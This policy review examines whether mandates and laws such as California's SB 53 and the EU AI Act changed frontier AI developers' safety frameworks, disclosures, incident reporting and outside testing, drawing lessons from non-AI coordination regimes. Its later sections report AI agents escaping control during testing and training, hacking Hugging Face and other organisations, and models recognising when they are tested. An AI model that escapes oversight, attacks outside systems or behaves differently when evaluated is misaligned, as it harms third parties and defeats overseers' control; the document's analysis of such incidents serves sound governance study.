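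*Mandated network formation* (Segato and Raab, 2019) followed four networks of healthcare providers from their creation until they began offering services, to learn which terms of a mandate help. A purpose set from outside helped members agree on goals. Freedom to divide money among themselves made the networks more flexible, as long as someone watched for members taking advantage. Rigid structures and deadlines did harm when they forced members to commit before they had developed working relationships. Four cases are too few to show how widely these findings apply, and the study ended before anyone could tell whether patients benefited.

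California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 is a larger test because it gave many groups of agencies the same order. Local agencies that share an underground basin must plan together to stop draining it, but they decide how. They can apply for state money, and if they fail, the State Water Resources Control Board can take over and charge them for it. In *Not Whether to Coordinate, But How*, Milman, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the 96 agencies in the 19 badly depleted basins where the first plans were due. They interviewed representatives of 55 agencies and followed more than 55 public meetings.

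| What the agencies agreed to | Basins |
|---|---|
| Make all decisions jointly, with binding effect | 7 |
| Make some decisions jointly, with binding effect | 4 |
| Make some decisions jointly without binding effect, but give each agency a target | 4 |
| Discuss plans, with each agency deciding for itself | 4 |

These groups differed most in whether their agencies feared losing independence. That fear was present in all eight basins that chose non-binding arrangements, but in only one of the seven that decided everything jointly. In that basin, water was so scarce and the prospect of state intervention so worrying that the agencies gave up some independence anyway.

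In each of the four basins that agreed only to talk, at least one agency had insisted on acting alone, and the others had to accept it. A mandate that doesn't specify how participants must cooperate can therefore let the least willing one decide. Separate plans made some sense in two of these basins, where the land was sinking in only one part. But after the interviews, agencies in four of the 19 basins withdrew from a plan, refused to sign it or sent the state information that contradicted their neighbours'.

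A survey of 107 agencies under the same law produced broadly similar results. The public policy scholars An and Tang found that city and county governments, which have many responsibilities, were more likely to join a basin-wide body than agencies that deal only with water. Agencies whose customers had narrow interests, such as farming alone, were less likely to join. Earlier trust and experience of cooperation, which usually help voluntary partnerships, made no clear difference. People designing mandates may therefore learn less than they expect from successful voluntary schemes.

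Neither study measured whether the water recovered. The state board did act on the threat behind the law, placing its first basin, Tulare Lake, on probation in April 2024.

### Conditions that recur

Successful arrangements differ from failed ones more clearly in the consequences for an individual organisation that does little than in whether organisations have to join.

| Arrangement | Was joining compulsory? | Consequence for one that did little | Result |
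|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | No | None | Small effect at most |
| Responsible Care | Only for association members | Mild pressure from peers | Pollution no better, accidents probably fewer |
| Carmakers' agreement | No | None for a single company | About 70% of the promised cut |
| Carmakers' regulation | Yes | Fines | Target met early, largely on paper |
| INPO | In practice | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible closure | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
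| Groundwater law | Yes | State takeover of the basin | From full joint control to talk |

Six famous cases, each with its own measure of success, cannot prove a rule, but other reviewers reached similar views. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King concluded that effective self-regulation depends on impartial compliance checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law. Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005. *Resources* (2007), the magazine of a Washington research institute, reviewed a set of voluntary programmes and found it hard to recommend them to governments that want major changes in behaviour.

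Someone outside the organisation also has to measure the result, a condition governments often neglect. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, which found that 118 did not require companies to report their results and 47 did not require any monitoring. Measurement is not enough by itself, since the EPA had excellent data on participants in its 33/50 programme but no means of acting on it.

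Cooperation was deepest where participants expected to suffer from one another's failures, as nuclear operators and the agencies in the driest basin did. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but a polluter could benefit from it while others did the work. The health networks and the groundwater basins both suggest that a government should fix the purpose and give participants some freedom to choose the method, although too much freedom lets a reluctant member reduce the joint work to meetings.

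### Where AI differs

The strongest of these arrangements depended on things people could count, such as kilograms of a chemical or unplanned reactor shutdowns. AI safety has no equivalent unit. Officials can count incidents and record test scores, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested. Carmakers used ordinary engineering to widen the gap between test results and performance on the road over more than a decade. AI developers could widen a similar gap within weeks, perhaps without intending to.

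Competition is also fiercer among frontier AI developers than it was among nuclear operators. Both groups are small, which makes peer pressure easier. But most American utilities in the 1980s had their own territories and regulated prices, so they did not lose customers when their engineers helped another plant. A developer that explains its best safety method to a rival may help the rival release a competing model sooner.

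It is also unclear how much an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. A disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island would probably bring heavy regulation for all of them. Smaller accidents might only send customers to competitors, in which case companies would have less reason to help prevent accidents involving other developers' models.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that AI harms often lack clear categories, and that nuclear safety and public health institutions built trust over decades of practice. Severe AI failures may leave too little time to learn that way. The carmakers' agreement ran for ten years before a law replaced it. AI models covered by a similar agreement would be obsolete long before anyone could judge its results.

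Insurance may be the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that would cover a few large companies against catastrophic losses. The insurer would have a reason to inspect these companies and could charge careless ones more. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and so has a stake in the idea, does not expect such an insurer to emerge unless the law makes cover compulsory. Unlike nuclear operators, who had to insure their reactors, an AI developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can release its model without cover.

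## Whether developers' conduct changed when pledges became law

Researchers could compare European carmakers' conduct under a voluntary promise with their conduct under a later law because both covered the same emissions. Frontier developers have since gone through a similar change. Many had already made promises similar to the legal duties when the AI Act's began to apply in August 2025 and those in California's SB 53 followed in January 2026.

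In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess how the new duties would affect companies' practices. Most of the evidence since then concerns published documents, and much less of it covers incidents and access.

### Safety frameworks

SB 53 could do little to increase the number of leading developers with a safety framework, because the largest American developers were already among the 12 companies that had one in December 2025. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still counted 12 in September 2026.

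In SB 53's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, legislators acknowledged that the largest companies were already publishing reports voluntarily, but objected that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), only a few models, all of them closed, are known or expected to pass the law's computing threshold. SB 53 therefore applies mainly to companies that had already volunteered, so their behaviour reveals little about how a reluctant developer would respond to a legal duty.

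Companies could still change the content of their frameworks. Zhu followed individual commitments through 12 revisions at seven companies, looking for changes in what a commitment covered, how binding it was, who had to act and what would follow from a bad test result. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section.

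That figure leaves out new commitments. The table includes them and groups Zhu's results by whether each revision came before or after SB 53 took effect.

| | Six revisions before 1 January 2026 | Six revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

Before SB 53 applied, developers' revisions to their commitments produced 84 gains and 113 losses. Afterwards they produced 166 gains and 117 losses, but 57 of the new commitments came from a single revision by Meta, which may have been responding to the law or catching up with rivals. Without that revision, the later figures are 96 gains and 106 losses. The counts also give minor and major promises the same weight. Anthropic's largest revision, in 2026, added 26 commitments but dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and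 that loss probably mattered more than most of the additions.

The best evidence that a law changed what a developer wrote also comes from Anthropic. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The company committed there to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in words that closely follow the statute. The timing and wording suggest that the law was the cause. The changelog goes slightly beyond what SB 53 requires, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

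Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from its main safety policy into the compliance document, and did not connect the two when it explained the revision. Dividing promises this way could let a company put what the law requires in one document and loosen the other more freely.

Some frameworks have become vaguer, though not necessarily because of a law. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research and development used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Before SB 53 took effect, the company removed the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

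SB 53 requires a large developer to justify material changes but not to list them. In the revisions they explained, companies failed to clearly announce 60 per cent of material changes before the law and 67 per cent after it. If vague announcements count as disclosure, the shares left unannounced fall to 23 and 35 per cent. With only three revisions before the law and five after, the sample is too small to show that the law made companies more secretive, but the figures give no sign that it made them more open.

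xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. Whether SB 53 required a justification depends on whether xAI passed the law's revenue test and on what counts as a material change, which the statute does not define.

Zhu relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. The models' classifications differed mostly on whether an announcement was clear or only partial, so the findings on weakening are more reliable than those on disclosure.

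### Test results and other disclosures

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a baseline for what companies disclosed before SB 53. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including the sources of their training data and their tests for dangerous capabilities. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Mistral's score fell 37 points in a year, Meta's 29, OpenAI's 14, Google's 6, Anthropic's 5 and Amazon's 2.

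Part of the fall may come from changes in the method. The researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. In 2024 every company submitted a report, often with information it had never published. In 2025 the researchers themselves had to gather the information on six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Still, the decline was partly real, because some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

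The index is a weak test of the EU's code of practice, which appeared only in July 2025. Signatories scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, so the scores are not evidence that the code had increased disclosure about safety tests.

Companies usually published the results of such tests but gave little detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, an overlap that can make a model look more capable than it is. A large developer could probably satisfy SB 53's duty to summarise its risk assessments without disclosing either kind of information. There appears to be no count of how many leading developers published risk assessments at release before and after the law, so the index is not enough to establish whether SB 53 changed this practice. An edition that scored companies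 on the same indicators after January 2026 would provide much better evidence.

Another California law, AB 2013, allows a clearer comparison because it covers training data, one of the subjects on which companies had been most secretive. Since January 2026, it has required them to disclose information about that data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). OpenAI's was short and general. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, which acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material. The companies probably published these documents because the law required it, but the public learned little from them.

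Companies did not fully comply with the AI Act's similar duty either. A year after the duty began to apply, more than 30 had still not published a summary of their training data.

The AI Act has had little visible effect among the many smaller publishers on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched about 4.2 million "cards", the pages that describe models, datasets and applications on the site, and found that only 1,394 (0.03 per cent) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. About 1,130 of these, including 955 of the 1,012 model cards, contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically no longer than a paragraph. Owners often claimed to comply, or passed the responsibility to users, without explaining how anyone would meet the requirements.

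These numbers do not show widespread lawbreaking. A publisher can comply without naming the Act on a card, and the Act exempts many open-source models from part of its documentation duties. The study also has no earlier period for comparison, and it stopped collecting new repositories only a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. It did find one clear change in conduct, when the owner of the image generator Stable Diffusion retired two old versions partly to prepare for the Act.

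### Incident reports

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any, because no official figures are available. California must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Outsiders cannot request the reports themselves because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

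Most of what is known comes from incidents that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI staff noticed in late May 2026 that models in testing had reached the open internet. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI published its fullest account on 26 August, admitting that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations, Engadget reported.

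These disclosures are more detailed than SB 53 requires incident reports to be, but they do not show that voluntary reporting works well. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators there were more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested these claims and that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

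If both figures are right and cover the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. That would be strong evidence that companies tell investigators more than they tell the public. It would be weaker evidence that legal compulsion caused the difference, because the complaint's figures alone do not show whether OpenAI would have given the higher number without a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in September, and that his office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions.

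CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit's main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit therefore does not test SB 53's penalties, which have a maximum of $1 million. The state is instead seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. Its reliance on older laws is consistent with California officials' view that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

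The complaint also contains some evidence that OpenAI's conduct changed. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before staff intervened. In the earlier case, more than a month passed between the first signals and the attack. If the account is accurate, OpenAI's detection improved more than its response did, and the Hugging Face attack is a more likely cause of the improvement than SB 53, which had been in force since January.

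No earlier period is a fair comparison for any of this. Agents have become much better at breaking into computer systems, so a rise in disclosures could reflect a rise in incidents rather than greater openness. The same problem affects the incident reports that companies have filed under the AI Act.

California may soon widen its own reporting duty. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

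### Outside testing

Unlike the EU's code, SB 53 does not require developers to let outsiders test their models. In 2026 Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). There is no good count yet of how many developers have given outsiders access to their models because of these rules.

In January 2026, developers that gave outsiders confidential access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) added in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

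The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, months after SB 53 took effect, followed the same pattern. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

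Goyal and colleagues tested how much such limits matter by training automated auditors with different amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's internal workings. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether small models treated two groups differently, but access was decisive when auditors had to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another one. Checking a developer's own account is more like the second task, although results from small models may not carry over to frontier ones.

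Developers' written promises do not reliably predict whether they will accept testing. Before SB 53 applied, xAI replaced, without explanation, its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. OpenAI made its promise to keep enabling "external research and government access" discretionary, and Zhu found that none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. Yet OpenAI continued to work with CAISI, and xAI signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026.

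Unlike the laws, CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and five leading developers joined without a legal duty, which is a strong result for such an arrangement. It is less clear what access they gave. The agreements and their results are secret enough that outsiders cannot compare the five companies or tell whether access has increased or decreased. OpenAI's work with Britain's AI Security Institute shows that voluntary access can be very deep, but one well-documented case does not show how much access other developers give.

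The evidence on whether these arrangements last is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the US government under a new administration, but the other three companies signed too recently for their conduct to be much evidence. The British institute lost early access to Anthropic's models with Mythos 5.1.

A legal power to demand access to models has not yet produced better results. The US government tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, while the EU had to negotiate for months to test the related Mythos 5. These cases are a poor comparison of voluntary and legally required testing, because US export controls complicated foreign access and the European Commission did not use its new powers to obtain the model. American cooperation was also not wholly voluntary after the Commerce Department imposed those controls.

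### Separating the laws from other pressures

The laws took effect while developers were also under other pressure to change. Models became capable enough to attack other companies, and the attacks caused public alarm. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers for a voluntary, independently verified agreement on the pace of development, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. OpenAI's detailed report in August could have been a response to customers, officials or its own staff as much as to any legal duty.

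Another problem is that companies knew in 2025 that the duties were coming, so a comparison that treats 1 January 2026 as the start of the law's effects assigns some of those effects to the period before it. Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025, for example, would be counted in the earlier period.

The AI Act allows a better comparison, between newer and older models from the same company, because the Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for models released before August 2025. If a developer improved the documentation of its newer models but not that of older models it still sells, legal pressure would be a plausible reason, since general public pressure should affect both. Researchers would still have to allow for the greater attention that new models receive.

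Researchers could also compare developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue limit with those just below it, since only the former have certain duties. But so few companies train models above the computing threshold that there might be only one or two on each side. California's first annual summary will provide official figures on incidents, but there will be none from before the law to compare them with.
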